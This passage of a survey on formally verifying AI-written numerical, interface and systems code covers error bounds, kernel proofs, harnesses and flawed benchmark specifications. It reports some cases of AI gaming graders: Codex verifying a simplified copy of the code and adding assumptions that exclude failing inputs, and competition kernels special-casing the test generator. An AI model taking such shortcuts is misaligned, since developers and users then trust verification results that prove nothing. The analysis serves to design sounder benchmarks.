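((*x*₁ + *x*₂)(1 + δ₁) + *x*₃)(1 + δ₂) = *x*₁(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + *x*₂(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂) + *x*₃(1 + δ₂)

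Each number picks up one factor for every addition that it takes part in, directly or as part of a running total. With *n* numbers, the first two go through all *n* − 1 additions and the later ones through fewer. A product of *n* − 1 such factors differs from 1 by at most about (*n* − 1)*u*, if we neglect terms in *u*². Therefore

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ about (*n* − 1) · *u* · (|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|)

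The derivation also shows that the method is backward stable, because the computed sum is the exact sum of slightly changed numbers.

For *n* = 1,000, (*n* − 1)*u* is about 1.11 × 10⁻¹³. If a program adds 0.1 a thousand times from left to right, the absolute values add up to 100, so the bound allows an error of 1.11 × 10⁻¹¹. The result is 99.9999999999986, an error of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹². If the program instead adds the numbers in pairs, then adds the pairs, and so on, each number goes through only ten additions, and the bound falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻¹³. The left-to-right error exceeds this smaller bound, so a specification can require a better method by setting the smaller bound, without naming a method.

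The bound depends on the absolute values, so it constrains the result very little when the numbers nearly cancel. If a thousand numbers have size about 1,000 and half of them are negative, their absolute values add up to about a million, and the permitted error is about 10⁻⁷. If the true total is 10⁻⁸, a program can return a total with the wrong sign and still satisfy the bound.

It also leaves out several things:

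- Overflow. Adding 10³⁰⁸, 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸ from left to right gives infinity.
- Underflow, which affects products more than sums. Multiplying 10⁻²⁰⁰ by itself gives 0, so the relative error is 100%.
- NaN ("not a number"), the result of operations such as 0/0. One NaN in the list makes the total NaN.
- Errors in the inputs, since the bound compares the result with the sum of the stored numbers.
- Compilers that reorder or combine operations.

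A full functional specification needs preconditions that exclude these cases or postconditions that say what should happen in them.

### What the tools prove

Most of the established tools for such proofs work with Rocq. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, survey them:

| Tool | What it proves |
|---|---|
| Flocq | General facts about rounding, for any base and precision, and the correctness of software versions of the basic operations |
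| Gappa | Bounds on the value or error of a given expression, with a proof that Rocq checks |
| FPTaylor | Bounds on the error of a fixed calculation, which may include functions such as sine, with a proof that the HOL Light prover can check |
| VCFloat | Error bounds for expressions, which a writer can combine with proofs about C programs |
| LAProof | Error bounds for inner products and matrix multiplication that allow for underflow, and a link from one matrix routine to its C code |

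Gappa and FPTaylor are automatic, but they only handle calculations without loops or with a fixed limit on the number of passes. A bound for lists of any length needs an argument like the one above, and libraries such as LAProof contain such arguments. Rounding can also change which branch a program takes, for example when a value that should be just above 0 comes out just below it. PRECiSA, another automatic tool, produces error bounds that account for this.

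Verus and Lean offered much less support for reasoning about floating-point code when researchers built the current benchmarks. Xie and colleagues had to leave floating-point problems out of their Verus benchmark. Lean had a floating-point type, but its addition was a compiled operation with no logical definition, so nobody could prove even that *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*.

Lean's support for floating-point proofs has improved quickly. George and colleagues report that Lean 4.34 has logical models of both common floating-point types, and they connect part of these models to their own library, FloatLib. The library includes a proof of the assumption behind the summation bound, that rounding multiplies a number by a factor between 1 − *u* and 1 + *u*, provided the number isn't too close to 0. They compared FloatLib's definitions with an independent test suite in more than 102 million cases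 and found no differences. However, the proofs are about Lean functions and don't show that a processor's instructions behave the same way.

### The NumPy tasks

NumPy calculates mostly with floating-point numbers, but the specification of a NumPy task in the Vericoding benchmark depends on the type of number the task uses. With integers or real numbers, "the result is the sum of the list" can be an exact postcondition, but it describes different arithmetic from NumPy's. With floats, the specification must fix the order of operations, include an error bound or use a weaker condition.

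Bursuc and colleagues don't count how many tasks use each type, but they print one that shows the weaker choice. Convolution combines two lists by multiplying and adding, so [1, 2] and [3, 4] give [3, 10, 8]. The Lean task uses floats, and its only postcondition is that the output has the right length, so a program that returns [0, 0, 0] for these lists passes. The Verus translation uses 32-bit floats and doesn't check the values either.

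In 2025 the larger NumPy set had the lowest success rate of any source in Lean, 7.6% for the nine models together and 5.1% for GPT-5, the best single model. Bursuc and colleagues think the cause is probably `mvcgen`, then a new Lean feature. Each specification in the set consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition, which `mvcgen` turns into proof obligations. They expect the rate to rise as models train on examples that use `mvcgen`.

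Their other results support this. In Lean the models did far better on the smaller NumPy set, which uses a plainer format, while in Dafny they did almost equally well on both sets. The functions in the larger set therefore don't seem much harder. But the smaller set has only 59 tasks, and the missing definition of floating-point addition may also have made some Lean proofs impossible. Without results by type of number, it isn't possible to separate the effect of the format from that of the missing definition.

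### Machine-learning code

The basic operations of a neural network have a reference implementation, usually in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, but no published table of right answers. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) uses PyTorch's version as the specification. A language model receives a PyTorch operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and writes a kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. Two fixed translators convert both programs to Lean, and the model must prove that they return the same 32-bit floats for every input. A separate verifier, VerCors, checks for data races and invalid memory accesses.

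Each model had up to five attempts at 30 operations:

| Model | Equal to PyTorch | Safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

These are single runs, so they don't show how much the results vary.

The proofs caught errors that ordinary tests would probably miss. The ReLU operation returns a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Opus 5 wrote a kernel that returned 0 if the input was below 0 and the input itself otherwise. This is correct for real numbers, but floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. For −0 the kernel returned −0, while PyTorch's definition gives +0. Opus 5 eventually fixed the kernel. GPT-5.6 Terra failed all five attempts at softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, because its code found the largest number with a library function that ignores NaN, while the reference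 passes NaN on. According to Browne and colleagues, an earlier system called ProofWright reasoned about integers or real numbers. Such reasoning can't detect either error.

IEEE 754 recommends but doesn't require a correctly rounded result for the exponential function, so Browne and colleagues represent it as an unknown function that appears in both programs. The proof then holds whatever the function returns. They assume that PyTorch and the kernel call the same function, which may be false if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU. They also assume that the SMT solver and the translation of the parallel kernel into a sequential program are correct.

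Requiring exact equality also fixes the order of the additions in a matrix multiplication, so the grader would reject a kernel that adds in a different order to run faster, even if its result were more accurate. Fast kernels often depend on such reordering, and an error bound would allow it.

### Checking a result without knowing the answer

A program can often check its answer by putting it back into the problem. If it solves 3*x* = 1 and returns 0.333, then 3 × 0.333 is 0.999, which misses 1 by 0.001. This difference is called the residual, and dividing it by 3 gives the error in *x*, about 0.00033, without knowing the exact answer. For systems of equations, the check must also allow for how sensitive the problem is. In the two-equation example, the wrong answer 0 and 2 has a residual of only 0.0001.

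A competition in summer 2026 used residuals to judge fast kernels for QR factorization. This factorization writes a matrix *A* as a matrix *Q* with perpendicular columns of length 1 times an upper triangular matrix *R*. For a matrix with *n* rows, *R* could differ from *Q*ᵀ*A* by at most 20 · *n* · 2⁻²³ times the size of *A*, and a similar limit applied to *Q*. The organisers encouraged entrants to use AI agents, and the winning kernel was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which calls NVIDIA's routine.

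Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the five best entries on 1,050 cases from the competition's own generator, with the same checker. The baseline passed all of them. The entries, which had passed every competition test, failed 155, 46, 327, 3 and 357 cases in order of rank, and the winner returned infinities or NaNs on some inputs. Four of the five contained special code for matrices that the generator produces. The specification was good enough to expose these failures, but the competition had applied it to too few inputs.

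The limits were also too loose for large matrices. At 4,096 rows the permitted difference is nearly 1% of the size of *A*. Fountoulakis and colleagues degraded the baseline by first rounding its inputs to 8 significant binary digits, and the checker still accepted 401 of 450 results on matrices with 1,024 or more rows.

### Simulations and AI-written proofs

In a simulation, dividing time into steps usually causes much more error than rounding. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. After one unit of time, the exact value is about 0.368. A program that takes ten steps and reduces the quantity by a tenth each time returns 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. Nearly all of the 0.019 error comes from the size of the steps, so a bound on rounding alone would miss it.

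Most equations in simulations have no solution that anyone can write down, but the solution is still a definite mathematical object, so a theorem can bound the program's distance from it. Fountoulakis and colleagues cite Sylvie Boldo and others, who verified a program for the wave equation, and Fabian Immler, who verified a solver that returns a range certain to contain the true value, accounting for errors from both step size and rounding. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to Markov decision processes, which model choices with uncertain outcomes. Its method narrows a lower and an upper bound on the answer, and a wide gap between them shows that the result is imprecise.

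AI agents are now building the mathematics that such proofs need. A keyword search by Fountoulakis and colleagues found 13 results on numerical methods among the about 182,000 theorems and lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Their own library, VSCL, has 1.7 million lines written by agents, including material from every chapter of a standard textbook on rounding errors. They also asked GPT-6 Sol to prove 60 statements from research papers, with and without access to VSCL, and all 360 attempts succeeded. Access to VSCL cut the average time by more than half when the library held at least one substantial result that the proof could use.

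These statements were about mathematics, and a language model had already translated them into Lean. VSCL's error bounds also assume the standard model, so they don't yet cover overflow, underflow or NaN, and nothing connects them to compiled code. Even a complete proof of a simulation would show only that the program solves its equations. Measurements would still be needed to check whether those equations describe the real bridge or weather.

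## Which software is correct only by human judgment?

A numerical program approximates an exact answer, even when nobody can write that answer down. A program that summarises a report or picks the next video to show has no exact answer to approximate, because its users decide whether the result is good. Business rules give exact answers on any given day, but the business keeps changing the rules. In image recognition, people agree on the right answer for most photos but can't write down the rule they use.

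### Summaries, search results and games

Suppose a program must summarise a report in at most 100 words, and the postcondition requires every sentence of the summary to come from the report. A program that returns only the first sentence, "The committee met on Tuesday", meets both requirements. The specification could also require the summary to include every important decision, but "important" would need a formal definition, and deciding what is important is most of the work of summarising.

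Even a narrow condition on accuracy can reject accurate summaries and accept inaccurate ones. Suppose the only numbers in a report are the 10 people a company hired in Leeds and the 20 it hired in York, and the specification requires every number in the summary to appear in the report. The summary "The company hired 30 people" would fail even though it is true, while "The company hired 20 people in Leeds" would pass even though it is false.

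A search engine has a similar problem. The natural postcondition, like the "in order" clause for sorting, requires each result to have a relevance score at least as high as those of the results after it. Unless the specification also defines the score, a program can give every page a score of 0 and return the pages in any order. Defining the score means putting the ranking formula in the specification, and people will disagree about whether that formula should rank the car or the animal first for the query "jaguar".

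Some requirements on such programs don't depend on taste. A search engine should list each page once and show no page that the user lacks permission to read. A video service should never recommend a video that a child's account blocks. For a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, a verifier can check that every generated level has a solution, but a level that nobody would enjoy, such as one with a single box one step from its target, would also pass this check.

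Designs can have detailed specifications, but they tend to exclude good alternatives. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) includes a program that checks a poster against its description. The description calls for a background of four columns in different bright colours, with one part of the title, "works in pro-gress", standing vertically in each. It has to allow for text that runs either up or down. The program fails any layout without four separate title elements, so it would reject a poster that looks identical but stores the title as one element.

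### Page layout and accessibility

Accessibility is the part of visual design with the most precise rules. *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.1*, a 2017 draft from W3C, the consortium that sets web standards, describes its criteria as "testable statements". One sets a minimum contrast between text and its background, which a program can calculate from the two colours. Another requires a text description for images. A program can check that the description exists, but a photo of a dog described as "image" would pass that check.

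Pages must also meet these rules at every window size and font size, and tests cover only a few. *Verifying That Web Pages Have Accessible Layout* (Panchekha, Geller and colleagues, 2018) presents VizAssert, a tool that checks a whole range of sizes at once. It translates the page, the browser's layout algorithm and a guideline into formulas, and an SMT solver searches for a window size and font size at which the page breaks the guideline. If the solver finds one, the developer can open the page at those sizes in a browser.

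The environment model here is the layout algorithm. The team formalised it from the public standard for CSS, the language that sets the sizes, colours and positions of page elements. They began this work in an earlier tool, Cassius, which covered too little of CSS to handle realistic pages. The new model passed 915 of 1,006 official browser tests, and the other 91 used features it doesn't support.

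To formalise a guideline, the writer must replace a design idea with something measurable:

| Guideline | Formal version | What the formal version ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Headings form a visual hierarchy | A higher-ranking heading is taller than a lower-ranking one | Colour, boldness, position |
| Text does not overlap | The rectangles reserved for two pieces of text do not overlap | The shapes of the letters |
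| Text meant for screen readers stays off the screen | Text that names one of nine social networks lies outside the window | Any other hidden text |

On 62 professionally designed pages, VizAssert found 64 errors and gave 13 false alarms. In one typical error, a page showed its section titles at 14 pixels and the less important links below them at 16. In one false alarm, the rectangle around the word "SALE" overlapped a date. The rectangle includes space for letters with tails, such as "q", but "SALE" has none, so a reader would see no overlap and the page met the guideline despite breaking the formal rule.

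The proofs cover windows from 1,024 to 1,920 pixels wide, which excludes most phones, and they don't cover changes that a page's JavaScript makes after loading. VizAssert also couldn't handle right-to-left text, such as Arabic. *Runtime BiDi Structural Verification Catches Right-to-Left Layout Defects* (2026) describes a detector for errors in right-to-left pages that ordinary accessibility checks miss. In *Modular verification of web page layout*, Panchekha, Ernst and colleagues (2019) sped up the verification of large pages by splitting a page into components and proving each one separately. On one large page, this was between 13 and 1,469 times as fast as earlier tools.

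Recent work on AI-generated pages uses similar rules as tests. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI agent's accessibility repairs for contrast, text size, button size and other properties that a program can read from the page's styles. The tool rejects any repair that worsens the result of one of these checks. In *LiveWorkspace* (2026), an agent must change the colour of one item among several. The grader requires the item nearest the target position to have the new colour and the others to keep theirs. The second requirement is a frame condition applied to a picture. A person checks the results of some other edits by eye.

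Simple visual checks also have gaps. *AesCode* (2026) counts a page as blank if its brightness barely varies and fewer than 0.5% of its pixels are dark. A completely black page passes this check, although the system's comparison with a reference design would probably catch it. *Editable Visual Design* (2026) first applies fixed rules for overflowing elements and missing files, then uses a vision model to judge balance and readability, which nobody has formally defined.

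### The logic behind an interface

Many interfaces consist of two functions. One takes the current state and a user's action and returns the new state. The other turns the state into what appears on the screen. The first is an ordinary function on data, so it can have postconditions and invariants like those in earlier sections.

Reservoir, the package index for Lean, lists a timer for conference talks written with LemmaScript, a tool that checks annotated TypeScript code in Dafny or Lean. The timer has 17 kinds of action and a verified history with undo and redo. The basic law of undo is short:

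undo(apply(*action*, *state*)) = *state*

A formal law can require "undo" to restore the previous state. If the user changes a talk from 10 minutes to 15 and clicks "undo", the length must be 10 again. But the specification's writer must decide what belongs to the state. If it includes the time remaining, and the user changes the talk's title and clicks "undo" five seconds later, the law requires the clock to go back five seconds too. Even a correct law can't show that the user will find the "undo" button.

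Midspiral, the group behind the timer, also built a system in which several people edit the same data. According to its newsletter *New Post*, every change passes through one verified function on the server, and a proof shows that no accepted change breaks the application's rules, whatever order the changes arrive in. Text editors and changes to the structure of stored data remain open problems.

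Quickstrom tests an interface from the outside and doesn't prove it correct, but its specifications cover whole sequences of actions. In *Quickstrom*, O'Connor and Wickström (2022) specify a three-minute egg timer with one button. The timer must start at 180 seconds, and every later change must be a start, a stop, a wait or a tick that lowers the time by exactly one second. Quickstrom clicks at random and looks for a sequence that breaks these rules.

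The liveness property that the time eventually reaches 0 is too strong, because a user who presses start and stop faster than once a second can prevent some correct timers from ever ticking. O'Connor and Wickström therefore check this property without using the stop button. They also leave open what the display shows after a stop, so that timers may either pause or reset, but this means the rule for stopping also accepts a timer that jumps to 9,999 seconds.

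Their larger test used TodoMVC, a to-do list that developers have built in many web frameworks from one English description. The formal specification took 300 lines, and 20 of the 43 versions they tested failed it. In one version, an item that a user had deleted by erasing its text came back after a click on "toggle all". All three versions that serve as reference implementations failed too, so a grader that required new code to match one of them would have required its bugs as well.

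The specification also covers behavior that the English description leaves open. The description states which items should appear when the user changes the filter, but not what should happen to a half-typed new item. O'Connor and Wickström assumed that it should stay. The most common fault, found in four versions, was losing this text when the user changed the filter or removed the last item. Some of these versions may not have violated the English description. The specification doesn't cover the page's appearance or the requirement that the list remain after a reload.

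### Rules that keep changing

Suppose a shop charges 5 for delivery, or nothing if the goods cost at least 50. The postcondition is that the amount due equals the price of the goods, plus 5 if that price is below 50. As with the table of discounts, this postcondition is also the program.

Writing the rule formally exposes a gap, because the rule doesn't specify whether the limit for free delivery applies before or after a voucher. If a customer buys goods for 60 with a 20% voucher, the price falls to 48, and whether delivery is free depends on which price counts. Only the shop can decide that. Next month the shop may lower the limit to 40 and exclude furniture, and a program that was correct under the old rule will then be wrong.

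A better specification might state only what should stay true after such changes, but even plausible rules of this kind can be wrong. For example, the rule "adding an item never lowers the amount due" would reject a correct program for a shop that delivers larger orders free. A customer with goods for 48 pays 53 including delivery, but only 50 after adding an item for 2. The shop wants this result because it encourages people to buy more.

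Other rules still apply when the prices change. The shop should charge the amount on the confirmation page, a refund should never exceed the payment, and a voucher should never make the amount due negative. A verifier can check these rules after every price change, though someone may have to repair the proofs. The rules leave most of the pricing unspecified, so a program that charges 5 for every delivery would satisfy them all.

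### Behaviour that examples define

Suppose a program must decide whether a photo contains a cat. The postcondition "the result is true if and only if the photo contains a cat" is clear to a person, but the verifier has only the pixels' colour values, and nobody can define a cat in terms of those. The writer can instead supply 10,000 photos with the right answers and require the program to match them. A program that stores these photos and their answers, and returns "no cat" for every other photo, passes. If one of the supplied answers is wrong, a program that classifies every photo correctly fails.

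The same difficulty appears in small interfaces. *ReDemon UI* (2025) lets a designer draw a page and record how it should react, and a language model writes the code. If the recording shows a counter going from 0 to 1 after a click, a program that always sets the counter to 1 matches it. Recording a second click that gives 2 rules out that program, but not one that stops at 2. Users can add recordings when the result isn't what they meant, and for a counter a few are enough because its rule is simple.

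A formal specification can require a cat detector to be stable, meaning that changing every colour value in a photo by at most 2, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, must not change the answer. A detector that was stable for every photo would be useless, because a cat photo can be turned into a dog photo in at most 128 such changes, and the detector would have to give the same answer for both. The specification must therefore require stability only around chosen photos whose correct answer is known. Researchers have built tools that prove this for some neural networks.

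Another requirement is that the program be right on at least 95% of photos its developers have never seen. This allows for a few wrong labels and rules out a program that stores the answers. Developers can estimate the percentage by testing a sample, but they can't prove it without a definition of a cat.

### How much of a program is checkable?

Companies that sell verification of AI-written code tend to be optimistic about it. In The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026), Carina Hong, head of the startup Axiom, calls code verification "probably the next frontier". Cade Metz of The New York Times quotes Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the startup &Truth, who argues that the methods now used to prove major mathematical conjectures also apply to software.

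Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in the Indian Express article: "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." He accepts that AI can verify some code. The article gives a social media service with millions of users as an example of a hard case. Metz adds that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

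Axiom reports that its system, which learned from mathematical proofs, also scores well on a benchmark for verifying code. That is evidence that AI can write the proofs, but Vasilescu's objection is about the specification.

O'Connor and Wickström write that a complete model of a business application with intricate rules tends to become as complex as the application. This supports the view that a full functional specification would be as long as the program, and that people would dispute it just as much. But they also point out that a specification can leave out details and cover only the most important behaviour. Their to-do list specification did this, and checking against it still revealed faults in almost half of the versions, including mature ones.

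The evidence suggests that interactive software such as the to-do list, the timer and the shared editor has a core that can be checked formally, because much of its behaviour follows from rules about state. The evidence is much weaker for search ranking, summaries and image recognition. Their checkable rules concern permissions, duplicates and length, and a program can satisfy all of them while giving useless results.

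A core's usefulness also depends on how many of users' problems it covers, which these studies can't show. O'Connor and Wickström looked for faults in behaviour and Panchekha and colleagues for faults in layout, but neither group counted the users who couldn't work out what to click.

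## What can be graded without a full specification?

Nobody can formally define a good summary, but a program that summarises reports still shouldn't crash, corrupt its memory or run forever. These requirements are the same for almost every program, so a verifier can check them without a description of the program's purpose:

- Memory safety: the program accesses only memory that it has allocated, stays within the bounds of each object, and never uses an object after freeing it.
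- Absence of run-time errors: no operation stops the program with an error, which Rust programmers call a panic. Common causes are an array index out of range, a division by zero, and integer overflow, when a result is too large for its type.
- Termination: the program finishes on every allowed input. A server should run forever, so for servers the requirement applies to each request.

The absence of data races, which the section on concurrent software covers, is another such property.

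### Binary search

Binary search finds a target number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The program keeps the first and last positions of that range in *low* and *high*, and compares the element in the middle with the target. If the range becomes empty, the program returns −1.

Suppose a binary search in C computes the middle position as (*low* + *high*)/2 with signed 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647. In an array of 2,000,000,000 elements, the first middle position is 999,999,999. If the target is larger than the element there, *low* becomes 1,000,000,000 while *high* is still 1,999,999,999. Their sum overflows, usually to a negative number, and the program then reads memory outside the array.

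A test can expose this only with an array of more than a billion elements. A verifier exposes it by considering all possible values of *low* and *high*. The usual fix is to compute *low* + (*high* − *low*)/2, which never exceeds *high*. Other faults in the same function fare differently:

| Fault | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| The middle is (*low* + *high*)/2 | The array above | Overflow |
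| *low* moves to the middle instead of one past it | With *low* = 3 and *high* = 4, the middle is 3, so *low* can stay at 3 forever | Termination |
| The loop stops when one element is left | The search for 7 in [1, 3, 5, 7] returns −1 | None |
| The function always returns 0 | Any search | None |

A function that always returns 0 passes checks for memory safety, overflow and termination. These checks don't require the array to be sorted, because a correct search for sorted arrays may miss the target in an unsorted one but still stays within bounds.

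### Which languages and tools provide these guarantees

| Property | Comes with the language | Tools that can prove it for other code |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Safe Rust, Lean | CBMC for C, Kani and Verus for unsafe Rust |
| No run-time errors | Lean, for the most part | CBMC, Kani, Verus, Dafny, SPARK |
| Termination | Lean, for ordinary functions | Dafny and specialised termination provers |

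Safe Rust is memory-safe partly because it panics when an index is out of range, so memory-safe code can still panic. Lean requires a proof that an ordinary function finishes, but it often finds the proof itself. It also defines results for some operations that would otherwise fail. Dividing a whole number by zero gives 0, for example, which prevents a crash but can hide a mistake.

CBMC, for C, and Kani, for Rust, are bounded model checkers. They translate a program into a logical formula and search for inputs that make it fail. The user writes a harness, a short function that calls the code with arbitrary values. A Kani harness for the middle position could look like this:

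```
#[kani::proof]
fn check_midpoint() {
    let low: i32 = kani::any();
    let high: i32 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(0 <= low && low <= high);
    midpoint(low, high);
}
```

The harness contains no statement about the result, but Kani checks for panics and overflow by default and would report a pair such as 1,000,000,000 and 1,999,999,999 for the faulty formula.

"Bounded" means that these tools unroll each loop only up to a fixed number of passes. They can check that no loop needs more passes, and if this check succeeds, the proof covers every execution the harness allows. Binary search needs at most 31 passes for any array indexed by signed 32-bit integers. A loop over a list of any length has no such limit, so the harness must restrict the length or someone must write a loop invariant.

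SPARK, a subset of the Ada language for critical software, treats the same properties as one step on a scale. AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* lists five levels:

| Level | What the tools establish |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code is valid SPARK |
| Bronze | Variables have values before use, and data flows as declared |
| Silver | No run-time errors |
| Gold | Key integrity properties, such as keeping critical data consistent |
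| Platinum | Full functional correctness |

### Termination as a grade

SV-COMP, an annual competition for automatic verifiers, tests six properties: whether a program can reach a marked error, accesses memory correctly, frees all its memory, has overflows, has data races, and terminates. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide termination for every program, so a tool must sometimes answer "unknown".

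*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the 2,328 C programs in the competition's 2025 termination category. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points, and a correct "can run forever" earns 1 if the answer includes a valid description of an endless run. A wrong "terminates" loses 32 points. The researchers used ten answers per program and treated any disagreement as "unknown". Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third among the competition's tools.

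However, when the models correctly answered that a program could run forever, only about 41% of their descriptions passed an automatic check. The models didn't have to prove termination, so a correct answer of "terminates" was only a prediction. A grader needs a proof, such as one showing that some quantity shrinks on every pass of a loop and can't shrink forever. In binary search, that quantity is the number of elements left in the range.

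### Someone still has to write the precondition

The correct formula for the middle position also needs the assumption in the harness. Without it, Kani could try −1 for *low* and 2,147,483,647 for *high*, and their difference would overflow. Similarly, a function that averages a list by dividing the total by the length fails on an empty list. Its writer must either require a non-empty list or decide what to return for an empty one, and that choice depends on what callers expect.

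At SPARK's Silver level, AdaCore has users write such conditions as preconditions, which the prover checks at every call. Each function thus passes the obligation to its callers, up to the code that receives outside data, where the program must check the data itself.

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RIOT, an operating system for small devices, in which a function copies a string into a buffer. The AutoSOUP tool found that the copy was safe if the string was short enough, then traced the string back to a public function that never checked its length. An attacker could therefore make the program write past the end of the buffer. If the grader had accepted the length limit as a precondition without checking the callers, the code would have passed.

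Preconditions are common in practice. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,005 CBMC and Kani proofs from 24 open-source projects. The median harness had seven lines and the median proof ran in 0.62 seconds, but 63% of the proofs restricted the inputs.

The study also found mistakes in 35 harnesses, 34 of which still passed. In a Rust library for x86 processors, an assumption meant to select the ordinary cases excluded every input, so the proof checked nothing. In Amazon's s2n-tls, a harness was supposed to check that two bytes, joined together, equalled an expected number. Because C evaluates `==` before `|`, the check succeeded whenever the upper byte wasn't zero.

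### The Rust standard library

The largest trial of these checks on existing code targets the Rust standard library, the basic functions that most Rust programs use. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) counts 33,955 functions. About 7,500 are unsafe, meaning that the caller must guarantee conditions that the compiler can't check. Another 3,000 are safe to call but use unsafe code internally.

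The effort began in November 2024 as an open contest with cash rewards. Contributors may use any approved tool, and every proof runs again whenever somebody proposes a change. In sixteen months they wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand. The team then built Autoharness, which needs no language model. For each suitable function, it generates a harness that supplies arbitrary values for all arguments. It produced 16,748 harnesses, and Kani verified 11,970 of them:

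| Type of function | Verified with a written contract | Verified without one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 67 | 10,127 |
| Safe, with unsafe code inside | 44 | 926 |
| Unsafe | 184 | 622 |

A contract consists of preconditions and postconditions. Including those with handwritten proofs, 989 functions met a contract, about 3% of the library. Most of the functions that passed without one were safe functions, for which the compiler already rules out many errors, so their proofs mainly add assurance about the unsafe code they call. Cook and colleagues are more cautious about the 622 unsafe functions in this group. Some may be harmless on every input, while others may break rules that Kani doesn't check, such as those on overlapping pointers.

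Autoharness skipped 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they are generic, meaning they work with many data types. Some harnesses probably failed only because they lacked a precondition. For example, Rust's `Duration` type stores a number of nanoseconds that must stay below a billion. Unless someone writes this rule as a precondition, Kani also tries larger numbers, which no well-behaved program would create.

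The effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the library's extensive testing. They value the proofs for the guarantee rather than for finding bugs. The proofs don't cover data races, and when Kani uses a loop invariant instead of unrolling a loop, it doesn't check that the loop ends.

### Language models that write harnesses

*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to turn existing tests into Kani harnesses. The model replaces the constants in a test with arbitrary values and deletes the assertions about the result. It made 294 harnesses from 494 tests in nine Rust libraries, at an average cost of $0.03 per harness. All the harnesses compiled, and running them revealed six bugs, all in a library for reading PDF files.

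One of the faulty functions converts bytes to text two at a time. If the input has an odd number of bytes, the function panics when it tries to read the missing second byte of the last pair. The existing test missed this because it used ten bytes. Kani found the bug with the check on loop limits switched off, which is a reasonable way to look for bugs, but a pass would not have been a proof. The harnesses also can't detect wrong results, because the model deleted the only statements about what the functions should return.

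In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), Amusuo, Patil and colleagues wrote CBMC harnesses by hand for parts of four embedded operating systems written in C and put 89 known memory errors back into the code. The harnesses exposed 66 of them (74%), and 8 more with higher loop limits. Each harness took 87 minutes to write on average.

AutoSOUP automates this work with GPT-5.3-Codex, and program analysis checks what the model proposes. It was tested on 60 known vulnerabilities in the same four systems:

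| Method | Vulnerabilities exposed | Valid harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSOUP | 40 of 60 | 93% |
| Codex with the same model and a general prompt | 17 of 60 | 32% |

AutoSOUP cost about $3 and took just over two hours per harness. It led to the discovery of 20 new vulnerabilities, which the team confirmed. It missed some bugs because CBMC doesn't report a write that overflows from one field of an object into another field of the same object.

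Codex often failed to compile the real function and instead verified a simpler copy it had written. It also added assumptions excluding the inputs that trigger the error. A benchmark that lets the model write its own harness would reward both shortcuts, so the benchmark's builder should supply the harness and fix the assumptions in advance, as with any other specification.

### What share of real bugs these checks catch

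The share of bugs that these checks can catch depends on the language. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues cite estimates that memory errors cause up to 70% of the high-severity vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, but these estimates don't cover other kinds of bugs. Checks of this kind might have caught about a quarter of the bugs that FM-Agent found in the VibeOS kernel. In the to-do list apps that O'Connor and Wickström tested, the language already prevents memory errors, and the checks would not catch a deleted item that reappears.

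The share also depends on how much of the code people check. In 23 of the 24 projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, the proofs covered 1 to 264 functions per project, out of as many as 12,570. In the other project, they covered none of the library's functions.

### Why the grade needs a partner

Checks for safety and termination take little effort and work on code that nobody has specified, but they reward an AI model for code that does very little. The model can avoid invalid memory accesses most easily by writing code that accesses no memory, and if it can't prove a difficult loop safe, it can delete the loop and pass.

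Models also pass these checks with code that nobody has shown to be correct. Fewer than half of the GPT-5.6 Terra kernels that passed Browne and colleagues' safety check also had a proof that they matched PyTorch.

Tests catch the most obvious cheats, since a search that always returns 0 fails almost any test suite. But the search that stops one element early, which also passes the safety proof, would pass a suite that tests only 3, 4 and 5 on the list [1, 3, 5, 7], because it gives wrong answers only for 1 and 7.

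A partial postcondition can catch some errors that a safety proof misses. For binary search, it could require that if the result isn't −1, the array contains the target at that position. This rejects a function that always returns 0 but accepts one that always returns −1. The specification is complete if it also allows −1 only when the target is absent and has a precondition that the array is sorted. Since binary search needs only these two short postconditions, a grader gains little by checking only safety. For a PDF reader or a network driver, whose full specification would be very long, a safety proof combined with tests may be the strongest practical grade for a benchmark.

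## Do benchmark specifications say what their authors meant?

Binary search needs only two short postconditions, but somebody still has to get them right. In a benchmark, a wrong specification distorts the scores. Several groups have looked for such mistakes since 2025:

| Set | What they examined | Method | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 specifications | Random tests, then equivalence proofs | 16 (8.5%) |
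| CLEVER | 161 specifications | Random tests | 18 (11.2%) |
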